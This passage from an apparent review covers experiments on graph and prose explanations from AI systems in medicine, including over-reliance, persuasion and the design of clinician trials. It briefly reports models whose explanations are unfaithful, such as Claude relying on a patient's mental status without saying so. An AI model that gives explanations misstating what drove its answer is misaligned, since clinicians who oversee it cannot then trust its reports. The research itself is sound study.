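The clinicians and the judge both favoured the new method overall on the first two questions, but they agreed on individual patients no more than chance would predict. The judge could help a developer choose between the two methods, but a hospital could not use it to identify which patients had received a poor explanation.

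Yeo and colleagues attribute the low agreement partly to ties. On the third question, one specialist called 45 of the 50 pairs a tie and another called none. The researchers point out that when two specialists both picked a winner on the first question, they picked the same one 68% of the time. But most specialists usually picked the new method, so they would have agreed about 64% of the time by chance. Ties therefore can't explain much of the disagreement on that question.

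### Why ratings cannot establish faithfulness

A clinician sees the same lisinopril graph whether the model worked through ACE and blood pressure or just associated the drug's name with high blood pressure, so she has no basis for scoring the two cases differently. She can judge whether the graph is plausible or medically correct, but not whether it is faithful. More raters, better training or a more detailed scale would not help, because raters would still see only the graph.

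Some studies include a rating called faithfulness. In the study by Yeo and colleagues, raters saw the analysis behind each explanation and judged whether the prose represented it accurately. This rating can reveal errors in the language model's description of the analysis, but not errors in the analysis of the predictive model. Yeo and colleagues tested for those separately by altering the patient data and measuring how the prediction changed.

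They also found that wording strongly affected ratings, even though the predictive model stayed the same. On the first question, the LLM judge initially preferred the new method's explanations to the older method's by 33–15. This margin fell to 24–23 when they removed the concept names from the new method's analysis. When they instead let a language model summarise the older method's readings into concepts, the judge preferred the older method's explanations by 39–11. Yeo and colleagues warn that a language model with strong medical knowledge "can produce fluent explanations from any source".

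Clinicians can still contribute once an experiment has shown what the model relied on. In the cheerleading case from Matton and colleagues, Claude relied on mental status without saying so. A psychiatrist could not have discovered this by rating Claude's explanations, but once told of it, she could judge whether mental status deserved so much weight.

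## Comparing graphs with text for readers who must check an answer

A clinician can rate a graph highly and still miss an incorrect arrow in it. A more direct test of usefulness than a rating is to give some readers an explanation as a graph and others the same explanation as text, include some wrong answers, and count the errors each group catches. Researchers have run a few such experiments with language models, using students and members of the public as readers.

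### The graph and the interface around it

Graphs did well in a study of school mathematics, *Improving Human Verification of LLM Reasoning through Interactive Explanation Interfaces* (Zhou, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025), in which 125 undergraduates each checked ten worked solutions. Nine of the ten contained a planted error, such as a miscalculation or a missing step. Readers decided whether each solution was right and named the faulty step in any they judged wrong. Each reader saw the solutions in only one of four formats.

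| Format | Solutions judged correctly | Faulty step found | Average seconds per solution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain chain of thought | 73.5% | 66.1% | 64.7 |
| Interactive text | 80.6% | 79.3% | 59.5 |
| Interactive pseudo-code | 82.5% | 80.1% | 60.1 |
| Interactive graph | 85.6% | 85.2% | 57.9 |

Much of the graph's advantage over plain text probably came from features other than the graph itself. All three interactive formats put the problem next to the explanation, summarised its key numbers and gave each variable its own colour. The interactive text and the graph also revealed one step at a time. The plain text had none of these features. Interactive text was 7.1 percentage points better than plain text, and the graph was 5.0 points better than interactive text. The differences among the three interactive formats were not statistically significant, and no two formats differed significantly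 in time. Zhou and colleagues did not test a static graph, which would have shown what the drawing contributes by itself. Their graph also had text beneath it, which some readers may have relied on.

The 85.6% reported in the abstract as an error detection rate is the share of all ten solutions that readers judged correctly. Someone who marked every solution wrong would have scored 90%, more than any of the four groups. A format that only made readers more suspicious would therefore have scored well. Finding the faulty step is a better measure, because readers can't locate an error through suspicion alone. Undergraduates can also check school arithmetic by redoing it, but clinicians often can't settle a medical question that way.

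### Opposite results for words and pictures

*Graphionale* (Wang, Ma and colleagues, 2026) controlled the content more tightly by using the same statements in both formats. GPT-5.4 wrote each explanation as an argument map, in which arrows run from premises to intermediate conclusions and then to the answer, and some arrows mark objections. Some readers saw the map as a graph, and others saw its statements as text with headings and bullet points. Only the graph let readers open and close branches or hover over a node for its full text, so any general benefit of interactivity should have favoured the graph.

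The 204 readers were US adults recruited online. They worked on either text-based logic puzzles or visual puzzles about patterns of shapes. For each of 15 questions, they gave an answer, read the AI's reasoning, and could then change their answer. The reasoning supported a wrong answer on five of the 15 questions.

| Effect of the graph compared with text | Logic puzzles | Visual puzzles |
|---|---|---|
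| Following the AI when it was wrong | −14.4 points | No clear difference |
| Replacing the AI's wrong answer with the right one | +12.7 points | −23.3 points |
| Rejecting the AI when it was right | No clear difference | +18.6 points |
| Satisfaction rating | −0.76 | +0.74 |
| Workload rating | +0.53 | +0.94 |

On the logic puzzles, the graph helped only on hard questions. Readers with the graph followed the AI's wrong answers to these questions 19.9 percentage points less often, or about 0.8 fewer of the four wrong answers they saw. Across all the hard logic questions, the share of sound decisions (accepting right answers and rejecting wrong ones) rose by a smaller 5.7 points, because most of the AI's answers were right. This increase fell just short of statistical significance.

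Some of that benefit may also have come from general suspicion of the answers. Wang and colleagues measured how much each reader enjoys effortful thinking. The graph did more to stop readers who enjoy it more from following wrong answers, but it also made them reject more correct ones. A clinician could harm a patient by rejecting a correct warning about a drug, just as by accepting a false reassurance.

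The graph hindered readers on both easy and hard visual puzzles. Wang and colleagues suggest that readers had to translate shapes into statements and keep the picture in mind while they followed the arrows. Several readers asked for highlighting on the picture instead. Most questions about drugs and diagnoses are more like the logic puzzles, but a graph explaining how an X-ray or ECG was read could cause the same trouble, particularly if it is shown apart from the image.

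For both kinds of puzzle, readers gave higher satisfaction ratings to the format that helped them less. A hospital that chose between a graph and a paragraph by asking staff which they liked could therefore pick the less helpful one.

The graphs could not have been faithful, because the researchers chose each answer first and had GPT-5.4 write reasoning to support it. They were still useful on the hard logic puzzles because the reasoning for a wrong answer usually contained a visible flaw. In an earlier check of 60 such explanations, half drew a wrong conclusion from valid evidence and 43% included false evidence. Logic puzzles also give the reader every relevant fact, whereas the lisinopril graph can mislead by omitting one, such as a pregnancy.

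### Merging twelve chains of thought

Parulekar, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Consensus*, use graphs to help a reader see where several attempts at a question agree and where they part. The method works like this:

1. Four small open models each answer the question three times, which gives 12 chains of thought.
2. A larger model turns each chain into a directed acyclic graph. It labels every step as a plan, a fact, an inference or a conclusion, and draws arrows to the step from its premises.
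3. Software groups steps from different chains that seem to mean the same thing, and a language model checks the groups.
4. Each merged step gets a weight, based on how many chains state it and how well supported its premises are.
5. The answer with the highest weight wins. The system traces the best-supported path back from that answer, and does the same for its rivals.

The weight of a merged step c is

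W(c) = α(c) × max<sub>h</sub> φ(h)

where α(c) is the share of chains that state the step, h is one of the sets of premises that the chains give for it, and φ(h) is the average weight of the premises in that set. A fact with no premises simply has the weight α(c). In the paper's example, 8 of the 12 chains state a step, and they support it with two different sets of premises, whose averages are 0.5 and 0.3. The formula uses the stronger set, so the weight is 8/12 × 0.5, or about 0.33.

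This 0.33 is not the probability that the step is true. The weight also shrinks with each step in a chain of reasoning. If 8 of 12 chains state each of three successive steps, the weights are 0.67, 0.44 and 0.30, although all three steps appear equally often. Parulekar and colleagues report that the paths to competing answers are usually about the same length, so the shrinkage rarely favours one answer. Readers in their study saw the count for each step, such as 8 of 12, which is harder to misread.

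Merging the chains barely improved accuracy, so the method's main attraction is what it lets a reader see. Across seven sets of questions, it was right 69.4% of the time, compared with 69.0% for a majority vote among the same 12 answers, and it processed about four times as much text. Its advantage was larger on tied votes, where it was right 49.4% of the time, compared with 40.9% for picking one of the tied answers at random.

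In a test of this, 18 graduate students each examined six questions, two in each of three formats. The questions came from stories, US tax law and medical exams. For each question, the students had to identify the main point behind the majority's answer and the step where the disagreeing attempts diverged.

| Format | Correct responses | Median minutes per question | Median effort (1–5) |
|---|---|---|---|
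| Graphs of the best path to each of two answers | 82% | 3.4 | 2.5 |
| Vote tally with all 12 chains of thought | 82% | 5.1 | 4 |
| Transcript of a debate between the models | 79% | 4.4 | 3 |

Fourteen of the 18 said they would prefer the graphs in future. The difference in effort between the graphs and the vote tally was statistically significant (p = 0.015), but the difference in time was not quite (p = 0.06).

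The graphs may have saved time because there was less to read. Software had already discarded most of the 12 chains and kept two paths, whereas students using the other formats had to do this themselves. A short prose summary of the same two paths might have been just as quick. Parulekar and colleagues already had a similar text, the numbered list of steps in the winning path that they gave a language model to judge quality. Giving that list to some of the students would have separated the effect of the graph from the effect of selecting paths.

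The students also did not have to decide whether an answer was right, although the majority was wrong on half of the questions. They showed that they could follow a disagreement, which is only part of checking an answer. The graph's labels gave the number of attempts behind each step, which should have made the question about the majority's main point easier, but students answered it no more accurately with the graph than with the vote tally.

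Agreement between models does not verify a step, as Parulekar and colleagues acknowledge, because models can make the same mistake. In one of their medical examples, a newborn has a defect in the abdominal wall to the right of the navel, and the question is what a heart examination will probably show. The correct answer is a normal result. The merged graph reached that answer, although seven of the 12 chains had chosen a heart defect. But a step that appeared in six chains identified the abdominal defect as an omphalocele, while the conclusion identified it as gastroschisis. These are different conditions, and heart defects are much more common with omphalocele. A reader who trusted that step because it appeared in six chains would have accepted the wrong diagnosis.

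A merged graph is also unlikely to be faithful to any one model. In another example, the winning path combined steps from all four models, and no single chain contained all of it. The extraction also added some distortion. When the students compared a sample of extracted steps with the original text, they judged 64% fully supported and 32% partly supported.

### Graph size and reading load

Wang and colleagues designed their graphs after sessions with ten volunteers, who found the early versions overwhelming. One volunteer suggested three to four layers with three to five nodes in each, or 9 to 20 nodes in total. Others complained that nodes containing whole sentences made them reread the text. The final version therefore shows a few words in each node and hides the rest until the reader asks for it. This makes a graph quicker to scan, but in medicine the hidden words could include a dose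 or an exception that determines whether the step is right.

Long chains of thought have far more than 20 nodes. *When the Chain Breaks* (Chen, Sritharan and colleagues, 2026) presents ReasonDiag, an interactive tool for finding errors in chains of dozens to over a hundred steps. It shows the steps along a line, marks suspected errors in red, and draws arcs to the later steps that depend on them. A second view groups the steps into sections and links each one to its premises. One student used the tool to trace a wrong answer in a 97-step calculation to a digit that the model had not reduced after borrowing from it.

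Sixteen people from a university tried the tool on two problems and were then interviewed. On a seven-point scale, they gave it an average of 6.25 for locating faulty steps, 6.00 for judging whether the reasoning was correct, and 5.44 for how clearly it showed errors spreading. Some said they could no longer tell which nodes were connected when many lines crossed. The paper says the tool helped people more than plain text did, but none of these participants worked with plain text alone, so there was no direct comparison.

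The red marks are also unreliable. On 13 chains that human annotators had checked, ReasonDiag's detector had an average recall of 0.801 and a precision of 0.306, so it found most of the errors but most of its warnings were false. Chen and colleagues accept this trade-off because a missed error is harder to recover from than a false alarm. But about 44% of the false alarms arose because the detector had wrongly flagged an early step and then flagged later steps that relied on it. A busy clinician who sees a whole branch in red may reasonably assume that it contains several errors, even when every step is correct.

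A different problem with a small graph is that a sentence may work just as well. The lisinopril chain has five variables in a single line, and anyone who can follow the arrows can also follow "lisinopril blocks ACE, which lowers blood pressure". A graph is more useful when several findings support a diagnosis and others count against it, because text has to present them one after another. This would explain why the graphs of Wang and colleagues helped only on hard logic puzzles. But every extra branch adds lines to trace, so graphs are most likely to be unreadable for the answers that most need them.

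Readers of the logic graphs reported a higher workload and caught more errors, perhaps because the graph made them check each step instead of skimming. Readers of the visual graphs also worked harder but did worse. More effort is therefore not always a bad sign, and workload scores have to be read alongside the number of errors readers caught.

Showing less of the graph may help. Later experiments on causal diagrams, using decisions such as buying a house, found that narrowly targeted information could improve choices, while extra information made them worse. Highlighting the relevant paths in a large diagram worked about as well as showing only those paths. But for a medical answer, someone has to decide which paths are relevant, and a program that selects them poorly could hide the arrow the clinician most needs to see.

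### What the reader already knows

Causal information can make people's decisions worse even when it is correct. In *How causal information affects decisions*, Zheng, Marsh and colleagues (2020) asked 1,718 people online how a new college student could avoid gaining weight. The options were a 30-minute walk every weekend, a healthy diet, avoiding friends, or less television. With no extra information, 88.8% chose the diet, which the researchers counted as correct. This fell to 82.7% among people who read a short text about the causes of weight gain, and to 80.1% among those who saw the same causes in a diagram. The difference between the text and the diagram was not statistically significant, so the harm seems to have come from the information rather than its format.

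A second experiment had the opposite result. Participants answered a question about what Bob, who has type 2 diabetes, should do about a burger night with friends. Among participants without diabetes, a causal diagram raised the share of correct answers from about 70% to 87%. Among participants with type 2 diabetes, the share fell from 61.5% to 50.0%, but there were only 23 of them and the drop could easily have been due to chance.

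Zheng and colleagues repeated both questions with new participants and got similar results for the weight question and for people without diabetes. The diagram reduced the share who said they were very confident about the weight question from 82.6% to 69.5%, but raised it from 41.7% to 68.8% for the diabetes question. The researchers conclude that people can use causal diagrams but have trouble combining them with what they already believe.

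However, the two questions differ in other ways. The correct answer for Bob was a chicken salad followed by a bike ride, because it addressed two causes at once, and a diagram that shows both causes makes that option easy to spot. Jane's question required people to choose the most important of several causes. The arrows had plus and minus signs but did not show the size of each effect, and the share who chose the weekend walk rose from 9.1% to 14.5%. The diagram may have misled people by using the same kind of arrow for small and large causes. The arrows in the lisinopril graph also do not show how much the drug lowers blood pressure or how much that reduces the risk of a stroke.

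If familiarity does matter, the same graph could help one doctor and hinder another. A general practitioner who has never seen Gaucher disease might learn something from a chain that links the missing enzyme to a swollen liver. A cardiologist reading about lisinopril already has a detailed understanding of how the drug works and would have to reconcile it with the graph's simpler account. But the participants in these experiments made everyday choices without any AI advice, and experts checking someone else's answer may behave differently. Familiarity can also make a wrong arrow easier to notice.

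### Studies with clinicians

A limited search found no experiment in which practising clinicians checked the same language-model answers with a graph and with text. Physicians have taken part in trials of prose explanations, and a few studies have shown graphs from other kinds of AI to clinicians.

Orłowska (2024), in *A mixed-methods investigation of clinician attitudes towards explainable AI*, a master's thesis from the University of Pavia, tested a causal-style graph on ten hospital doctors. Each reviewed ten real COVID-19 patients, along with a prediction that the patient should go home or stay in hospital. Three explanations accompanied every prediction:

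- a bar chart of SHAP scores for the patient's characteristics
- a decision tree with the patient's route highlighted
- a Bayesian network, which is a directed acyclic graph with probabilities attached

The doctors rated the Bayesian network lowest and the bar chart highest, both for being easy to understand and for helping them decide. The five infectious-disease specialists almost never picked the network as the best explanation, while the five emergency doctors picked it in about one case in five and found all three explanations equally helpful. Orłowska concludes that the network required too much effort. That may be true, but doctors also had to interpret conditional probabilities, so a simpler graph might have done better. The study had no written explanation for comparison.

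The doctors agreed with 86% of the predictions, although half of the predictions were wrong. The ten doctors made 100 decisions, 50 of them about wrong predictions, so they must have accepted at least 36 wrong predictions. They rated the explanations one at a time but said whether they agreed with the prediction only after seeing all three, so the thesis's results can't show which explanation, if any, encouraged them to accept wrong predictions. The correct predictions also always came first, which may have led the doctors to trust the later ones.

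TxGNN, a 2024 model, predicts new uses for existing drugs and shows its reasons as paths through a medical knowledge graph, from the disease to the drug. It is not a language model. Users can choose to see more or fewer paths. *A foundation model for clinician-centered drug repurposing* describes an evaluation in which five clinicians, five clinical researchers and two pharmacists looked at 16 drug-disease pairs and indicated whether they agreed with the model's prediction for each. This is a better test than a satisfaction survey because it includes wrong predictions that the experts could catch. But 12 of the 16 predictions were accurate, so an expert who agreed with all of them would have been right 75% of the time, and each expert had only four chances to catch an error.

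*Evidence-Based Intelligent Diagnostic and Therapeutic Visualization System with Large Language Models* (2026) compares a medical language model's diagnoses with and without a knowledge graph in 30 cases. The graph produced very large gains on five measures of trust, including how transparent the diagnosis seemed and how easily a user could trace the evidence. However, another language model simulated the users. Because it can read every node instantly and is under no time pressure, its ratings are poor evidence of how much effort the graph would take a doctor to read. They also don't show whether a doctor would have noticed a wrong diagnosis.

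## Measuring what explanations do to clinicians' decisions

Researchers usually study how explanations affect medical decisions through vignette studies, in which clinicians judge written or pictured cases instead of treating patients. The clinicians see advice from an AI system, some of it wrong, and the researchers compare the clinicians' decisions with the known answers. The larger studies have tested prose, rankings of input features and highlighted images rather than graphs, but the outcomes they measure matter just as much for graphs.

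### What to measure

Diagnostic accuracy is the share of cases a clinician gets right after seeing the advice. It is the most important outcome, but clinicians can reach the same accuracy in different ways. One may accept all the advice, while another catches the system's mistakes but also rejects some of its correct advice. Researchers therefore also record how often clinicians follow correct advice and how often they follow wrong advice, which is called over-reliance.

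A study can't measure over-reliance on advice if all the advice is correct. *Explainable AI decision support improves accuracy during telehealth strep throat screening* (2024) reports a study that gave participants only correct advice, so anything that made them more likely to accept it would have raised their accuracy.

Researchers can also overestimate over-reliance. Many count a clinician as following the advice whenever her diagnosis matches the system's, but she might have made the same mistake without it. Asking for her diagnosis before and after she sees the advice avoids this problem by showing whether she changed her mind.

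Doctors' confidence should match their accuracy. If a doctor is 80% confident in each of ten diagnoses, about eight of them should be right. Some researchers report the correlation between confidence and accuracy instead, but this is a weaker standard because doctors who are all 20 points too confident can still have a perfect correlation. An explanation can also raise confidence without a similar rise in accuracy. He, Ying and colleagues (2026), in *Explainable deep learning framework incorporating medical knowledge for insulin titration in diabetes*, gave doctors an AI system that recommends insulin doses and explains them. Senior doctors reported more confidence when they used it, although their accuracy barely changed.

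Time matters because a clinician who spends an extra minute on every explanation has less time for patients. But a very fast decision may mean that she accepted the advice without checking it, so researchers need to look at time and accuracy together.

### When a persuasive explanation is better

Whether an explanation improves accuracy depends on how often the advice is right. Suppose that a clinician who overrides correct advice always ends up with a wrong answer. Her accuracy is then

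accuracy = p × c + (1 − p) × (1 − w) × r

where p is the share of advice that is right, c is the share of correct advice she follows, w is the share of wrong advice she follows, and r is how often she finds the right answer after overriding wrong advice.

In this invented example, r is one half. Explanation A is persuasive, and explanation B makes readers more critical.

| | Explanation A | Explanation B |
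|---|---|---|
| Correct advice followed | 95% | 85% |
| Wrong advice followed | 60% | 20% |
| Accuracy if 80% of the advice is right | 0.80 | 0.76 |
| Accuracy if 50% of the advice is right | 0.575 | 0.625 |

When 80% of the advice is right, explanation A gives 0.8 × 0.95 + 0.2 × 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.80, and explanation B gives 0.8 × 0.85 + 0.2 × 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.76. B doubles the share of wrong advice that readers override, from 40% to 80%, but triples the share of correct advice they reject, from 5% to 15%. A is better when more than two-thirds of the advice is right, and B is better when less than two-thirds is.

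The balance also depends on r, how often a clinician who rejects wrong advice then finds the right answer. On a yes-or-no question, rejecting a wrong answer always gives the right one, so r is 1 and A is better only if more than 80% of the advice is right. If r is 0.1, A is better whenever more than about 29% of the advice is right.

Accuracy also counts every error equally. Suppose the advice is right for 80 of 100 patients. With explanation A, clinicians follow wrong advice for 12 patients and reject correct advice for 4. With explanation B, they follow wrong advice for 4 and reject correct advice for 12. Both lead to 16 errors, but B may be safer if the wrong advice is to give lisinopril to pregnant women and the correct advice is a minor change of dose.

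### From highlighted images to written reasoning

An older trial showed that explanations may not protect clinicians from bad advice. In *Measuring the impact of AI in the diagnosis of hospitalized patients*, Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2023) asked 457 hospital clinicians in 13 US states to diagnose pneumonia, heart failure and chronic obstructive pulmonary disease in nine vignettes of patients with acute respiratory failure. Of these clinicians, 226 saw AI predictions with image-based explanations and 231 saw predictions alone.

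Jabbour and colleagues found that showing clinicians a standard model's predictions with explanations raised their accuracy by 4.4 percentage points over the baseline. Systematically biased predictions lowered it by 11.3 points, and adding explanations did not mitigate the harm. Written reasoning might have worked better, because the explanations were highlighted images, which give doctors no stated claim to dispute.

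In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026) tested how written reasoning from GPT-4 affected the diagnoses of 101 US radiologists. Each radiologist diagnosed 20 patients from a short description and one or two CT or MRI scans, typing the diagnosis instead of choosing from a list. A control group had no AI support. The others saw one of three kinds of GPT-4 output, with the model's mistakes left in: a bare answer, a ranked list of five possible diagnoses with short justifications, or a single diagnosis with a chain of thought.

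The last two columns below show how often the radiologists' diagnoses matched the model's. The ranges cover cases with both correct and incorrect explanations.

| Format | Model's accuracy | Radiologists' gain over no support | Match when the model was right | Match when the model was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bare answer | 75% | 5.0 points | 81–90% | 25–31% |
| Ranked list | 65% for its first diagnosis | 2.5 points | 75–88% | 63–80% |
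| Chain of thought | 80% | 12.2 points | 91–94% | 30% |

Chain of thought was the only format that clearly beat no support. It also beat the bare answer by 7.2 points (95% confidence interval 0.3 to 14.2).

Radiologists who saw the ranked list repeated the model's wrong first diagnosis far more often than the other groups. Spitzer and colleagues suggest that five named options make a list look complete, so doctors stop considering others. However, the list's first diagnosis was wrong in seven cases, compared with five for the bare answer and four for the chain of thought. The radiologists may have found those extra cases harder, and some would have made the same mistakes without AI.

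Better advice could explain part of the chain of thought's advantage, since the chain of thought was right in 16 cases and the bare answer in 15. If the two formats were otherwise right about the same patients, the extra case could account for at most 5 of the 7.2 points. The advantage remained in a regression that adjusted for whether the model's diagnoses and explanations were correct (p = 0.016).

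The researchers also separately analyzed the cases where all three formats were equally right or equally wrong, and found that the chain of thought had no significant effect. Radiologists got 94.0% of these cases right with the chain of thought, 95.8% with the ranked list and 89.6% with the bare answer. This result doesn't rule out a benefit, because the scores left little room for improvement and the percentages are consistent with only eight cases.

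Length may matter too. The chain of thought averaged 189 words and the bare answer 63, so the longer text would take roughly half a minute more to read. After adjusting for decision time and text length, the researchers found that the chain of thought led the bare answer by only 2.5 points. But if reasoning helps by making doctors look at a case for longer, this adjustment removes a real benefit. The experiment is reasonable evidence that written reasoning can help radiologists, but the size of the effect is very uncertain.

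Spitzer and colleagues conclude that the chain of thought helped radiologists find and correct the model's errors. That fits the comparison with the ranked list, but not the comparison with the answer alone. Radiologists repeated wrong diagnoses about as often with the chain of thought as with only the answer; the chain of thought mainly led them to follow correct advice more often. They also accepted correct diagnoses slightly more often when the reasoning was wrong (94.0%) than when it was right (90.8%), which is hard to explain if they were checking each step.

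Being persuaded by GPT-4 helped the radiologists because GPT-4 alone was more accurate than any of the groups. A satisfaction survey would probably not have shown the differences, because the radiologists found the three formats about equally helpful.

### Lay people and physicians looking at skin

*Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology* (Xu, Hu and colleagues, 2025; published in *Nature Medicine* in August 2026) reports two experiments on skin disease. In one, 623 lay people each classified 12 photographs as melanoma (a dangerous skin cancer) or a harmless mole. The AI was right about ten of the 12. Everyone saw its prediction and confidence, and some groups also saw a heat map, similar images or a prose explanation.

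AI advice raised average accuracy from 69.7% to 75.8%. The table gives the change in percentage points for each format.

| Format | All images | AI right | AI wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bare prediction | +4.8 | +8.6 | −14.6 |
| Heat map | +5.5 | +9.5 | −15.3 |
| Similar images | +6.3 | +10.9 | −17.0 |
| Prose | +7.7 | +13.4 | −21.1 |

Prose had the largest effect, both when the AI was right and when it was wrong. It did best overall because the AI was usually right, although the overall differences between formats were not statistically significant. Compared with the bare prediction, prose added 4.8 points when the AI was right and subtracted another 6.5 when it was wrong. If those effects stayed the same at other levels of AI accuracy, prose would be better than the bare prediction only when the AI was right more than about 58% of the time.

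Most of the improvement came on images of harmless moles, where accuracy rose by 11.1 points. Since half the images showed melanoma, accuracy on melanomas must have risen by only about one point. The advice mainly reduced false alarms, which is useful but much less important than finding cancers.

Lay readers were poor judges of the prose. Three dermatologists rated the explanations, and prose had its clearest advantage over heat maps among those they rated low quality. When the AI was right, low-quality prose led to 11.7 points more improvement than low-quality heat maps. The prose rarely invented signs of disease, but it often cited vague criteria that the mole only partly met. In one case, the AI mistook an unusual but harmless mole for melanoma, and the explanation pointed out that the mole's two halves did not match. A lay reader could see the asymmetry but would not know that harmless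 moles can also be asymmetrical.

In the second experiment, 153 primary care physicians did a harder task: each looked at 12 photographs and typed up to three possible diagnoses. Without AI, their first diagnosis was right 11.5% of the time. AI advice raised this by 21.5 percentage points on average. Adding a prose explanation did not increase the gain, which was 25.8 points with the prediction alone and 17.7 with prose.

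Zewe's MIT news article, *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise*, reports that clinicians did best with the prediction alone. The averages match that claim, but the 8.1-point difference could easily be due to chance (p = 0.268).

Xu and colleagues also conclude that physicians resisted wrong advice, because their accuracy hardly changed on the images where the AI was wrong. This is much weaker evidence of resistance than it seems, because accuracy that started at about 11.5% could not fall far. A physician who replaced her own wrong diagnosis with the AI's wrong diagnosis would get the same score.

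The bigger problem was probably that physicians ignored good advice. The AI was right about roughly four-fifths of the images, but physicians who saw its advice ranked the correct diagnosis first only about a third of the time. They included it among their three answers about 60% of the time, so many may have listed the AI's suggestion below their own.

The researchers compared the physicians with 320 medical students and classed people as "deferential" if they were right only when the AI was right. After adjusting for other differences, deference was 6.7 percentage points more common among students. But this definition also covers people who find the task hard. A physician who ignored the AI and had an 11.5% chance of being right would miss two or three images in a row about three-quarters of the time, and could then count as deferential.

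Physicians' confidence also correlated more strongly with their accuracy when they had prose explanations (0.49) than when they had no AI (0.08). This may have helped them, because a physician who knows which of her diagnoses are doubtful can ask a dermatologist about those patients. Among lay people, prose explanations weakened this correlation when the AI was wrong.

### Seeing the advice first

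Half of the participants in each skin experiment made their own diagnosis before seeing the AI's. The others saw the advice immediately, then reconsidered their answer with the advice hidden. Among lay people, showing the advice first raised the share of deferential participants by an average of 8.4 percentage points, but the increase was not statistically significant after adjustment. Among physicians who read prose explanations, the share rose by 19.0 percentage points.

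Xu describes this as particularly strong deference in *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*, an article from Columbia DBMI, Xu's department. But the 153 physicians were spread over eight conditions, with about 19 in each, so the increase amounts to roughly four people. Final accuracy also did not differ significantly between the two orders, for physicians or lay people. Clinicians are still sensible to form their own view first, because it gives them something to compare with the advice, but these experiments provide only modest support for requiring it.

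### Why acceptance is not accuracy

Some researchers measure whether clinicians accept advice but not whether the advice improves their decisions. *Comparison of SHAP and clinician friendly explanations* (2025) describes a study of 63 surgeons and physicians with experience ordering blood products before operations. They made a decision, saw the AI's recommendation, and could then change their minds. The recommendation came in three versions: alone, with SHAP scores that ranked the patient's characteristics by their contribution, and with both SHAP scores and a clinical interpretation.

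The researchers measured acceptance with the weight of advice, which is how far a person moves towards a recommendation, as a fraction of the distance from their initial decision. If a surgeon plans to order two units of blood, the system recommends four, and she settles on three, the weight is 0.5. Among senior clinicians, the average weight was 0.34 with the recommendation alone, 0.57 with SHAP added, and 0.73 with both SHAP and the clinical interpretation.

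The clinical interpretation clearly made the advice more persuasive, but the weight doesn't measure whether surgeons were right to follow it. A surgeon who fully adopts a wrong recommendation gets the highest possible weight, 1. Trust, satisfaction and usability ratings rose and fell with acceptance, so they don't measure this either.

In the invented example, when the advice is right 80% of the time, readers accept 88% of it with explanation A and 72% with explanation B. When it is right half the time, they accept 77.5% with A and 52.5% with B. A study that measured only acceptance would favour A in both situations, although B leads to better decisions when half the advice is wrong.

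### Task, expertise and the quality of advice

Differences between the tasks explain some of the conflict in the results. A physician who can't name a rash may recognise the disease as soon as she sees its name, so an explanation adds little. A radiologist can compare a chain of thought with the scan, which may make her more willing to accept a correct but unexpected diagnosis. A lay person looking at a mole may have little evidence besides the explanation.

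Explanations have given specialists only small benefits. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, a 2026 review, describes a study in which 35 neurosurgeons read brain scans. Their accuracy rose from 82.5% to 87.7% with AI predictions, then to 88.5% with highlighted images, but the second increase was not statistically significant. In *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy* (2025), explanations raised the balanced accuracy of 76 dermatologists from 79.9% to 82.7%. Of these dermatologists, 34 did better with explanations, but 20 did worse.

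Clinicians' expertise affects how much explanations help them. In the insulin study by He and colleagues, junior doctors became more accurate and senior doctors hardly changed, perhaps because the juniors learned things from the explanations that the seniors already knew. But expertise does not reliably protect clinicians against bad advice. Biased predictions misled the hospital clinicians in the 2023 trial, and experienced radiologists often repeated the first diagnosis on a ranked list when it was wrong.

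The accuracy of the advice may matter most. In both the radiology and skin experiments, the advice was right often enough that relying on it more usually improved decisions. For the physicians' skin task, the researchers chose images so that the AI would be right about 79% of the time. On its full test set, the same model had a balanced accuracy of only 48% on the four main diseases. If a hospital used this model on ordinary patients, over-reliance could do much more harm than the experiment suggests.

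Models newer than GPT-4 should give better advice, so explanations that persuade clinicians to follow it should help more on average. But a hospital needs to know how accurate the advice is for its own patients, since a model that does well overall may do badly on a rare disease.

### Useful explanations that may not be faithful

None of these studies tested whether an explanation represented what had produced the advice. The explanations in the skin experiments could hardly have done so, because a separate image classifier made the diagnosis. GPT-4V, a version of GPT-4 that can read images, then wrote reasons for it without access to the classifier's internal workings. These explanations still changed lay people's decisions and may have improved physicians' judgement of their own accuracy.

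The chain of thought shown to the radiologists came from the model that made the diagnosis, so it might have been faithful, but the researchers did not alter the steps to see whether the diagnosis changed. SHAP scores are at least calculated from a model's behaviour. Adding a clinical interpretation made the advice more acceptable than showing SHAP scores alone, but that does not make the interpretation a better account of the model.

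A trial of the lisinopril graph could likewise show that it was useful, but not that it was faithful. To learn whether faithfulness itself helps doctors, researchers would have to compare faithful and unfaithful explanations of the same advice.

Developers can also make an explanation less faithful while trying to make it more useful. To explain a model's recommended insulin doses, He and colleagues calculated how much each patient characteristic contributed, but they penalized results that conflicted with medical knowledge. Doctors then saw fewer unreasonable explanations. However, if the model had raised a dose for an unreasonable reason, the penalties could have hidden that reason from the doctors.

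## Designing a trial of graph explanations with clinicians

A hospital deciding whether to show clinicians a graph should compare it with a one-sentence explanation or the bare answer, since these simpler options may work just as well. The safest way to start is a randomised trial with written cases, where wrong advice can't harm a patient. Each hospital should set its own thresholds before it sees any results. The ones suggested below are judgements, not established standards.

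### Checks before recruiting anyone

The team first freezes the model, the prompt and the graph database, since an update to any of them could change the graphs. It then runs four checks, in order, on cases from its own hospital.

| Check | What the team does | Stop if |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of the advice | Compares the system's answers with answers agreed by specialists | Clinicians working alone are clearly more accurate |
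| Medical correctness | Has two specialists independently mark every arrow and list missing factors | More than, say, 10% of graphs have a wrong arrow or lack a factor that should change the decision |
| Dependence | Changes the links that the graph presents as decisive, and reruns the system | The answer changes no more often than between identical runs |
| Readability | Asks five to ten clinicians to explain the graph and find a planted error | Most of them can't do it in the time they would have in clinic |

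The second check is stricter than it looks because the chance of an error grows with the number of arrows. If 98% of arrows are right and errors are independent, about 10% of graphs with five arrows contain at least one wrong arrow, as do about 26% of graphs with 15 arrows.

Developers may be tempted to pass this check by deleting wrong arrows from the graph, which could hide a bad reason that the advice depends on. The team should repeat the dependence check after any edit.

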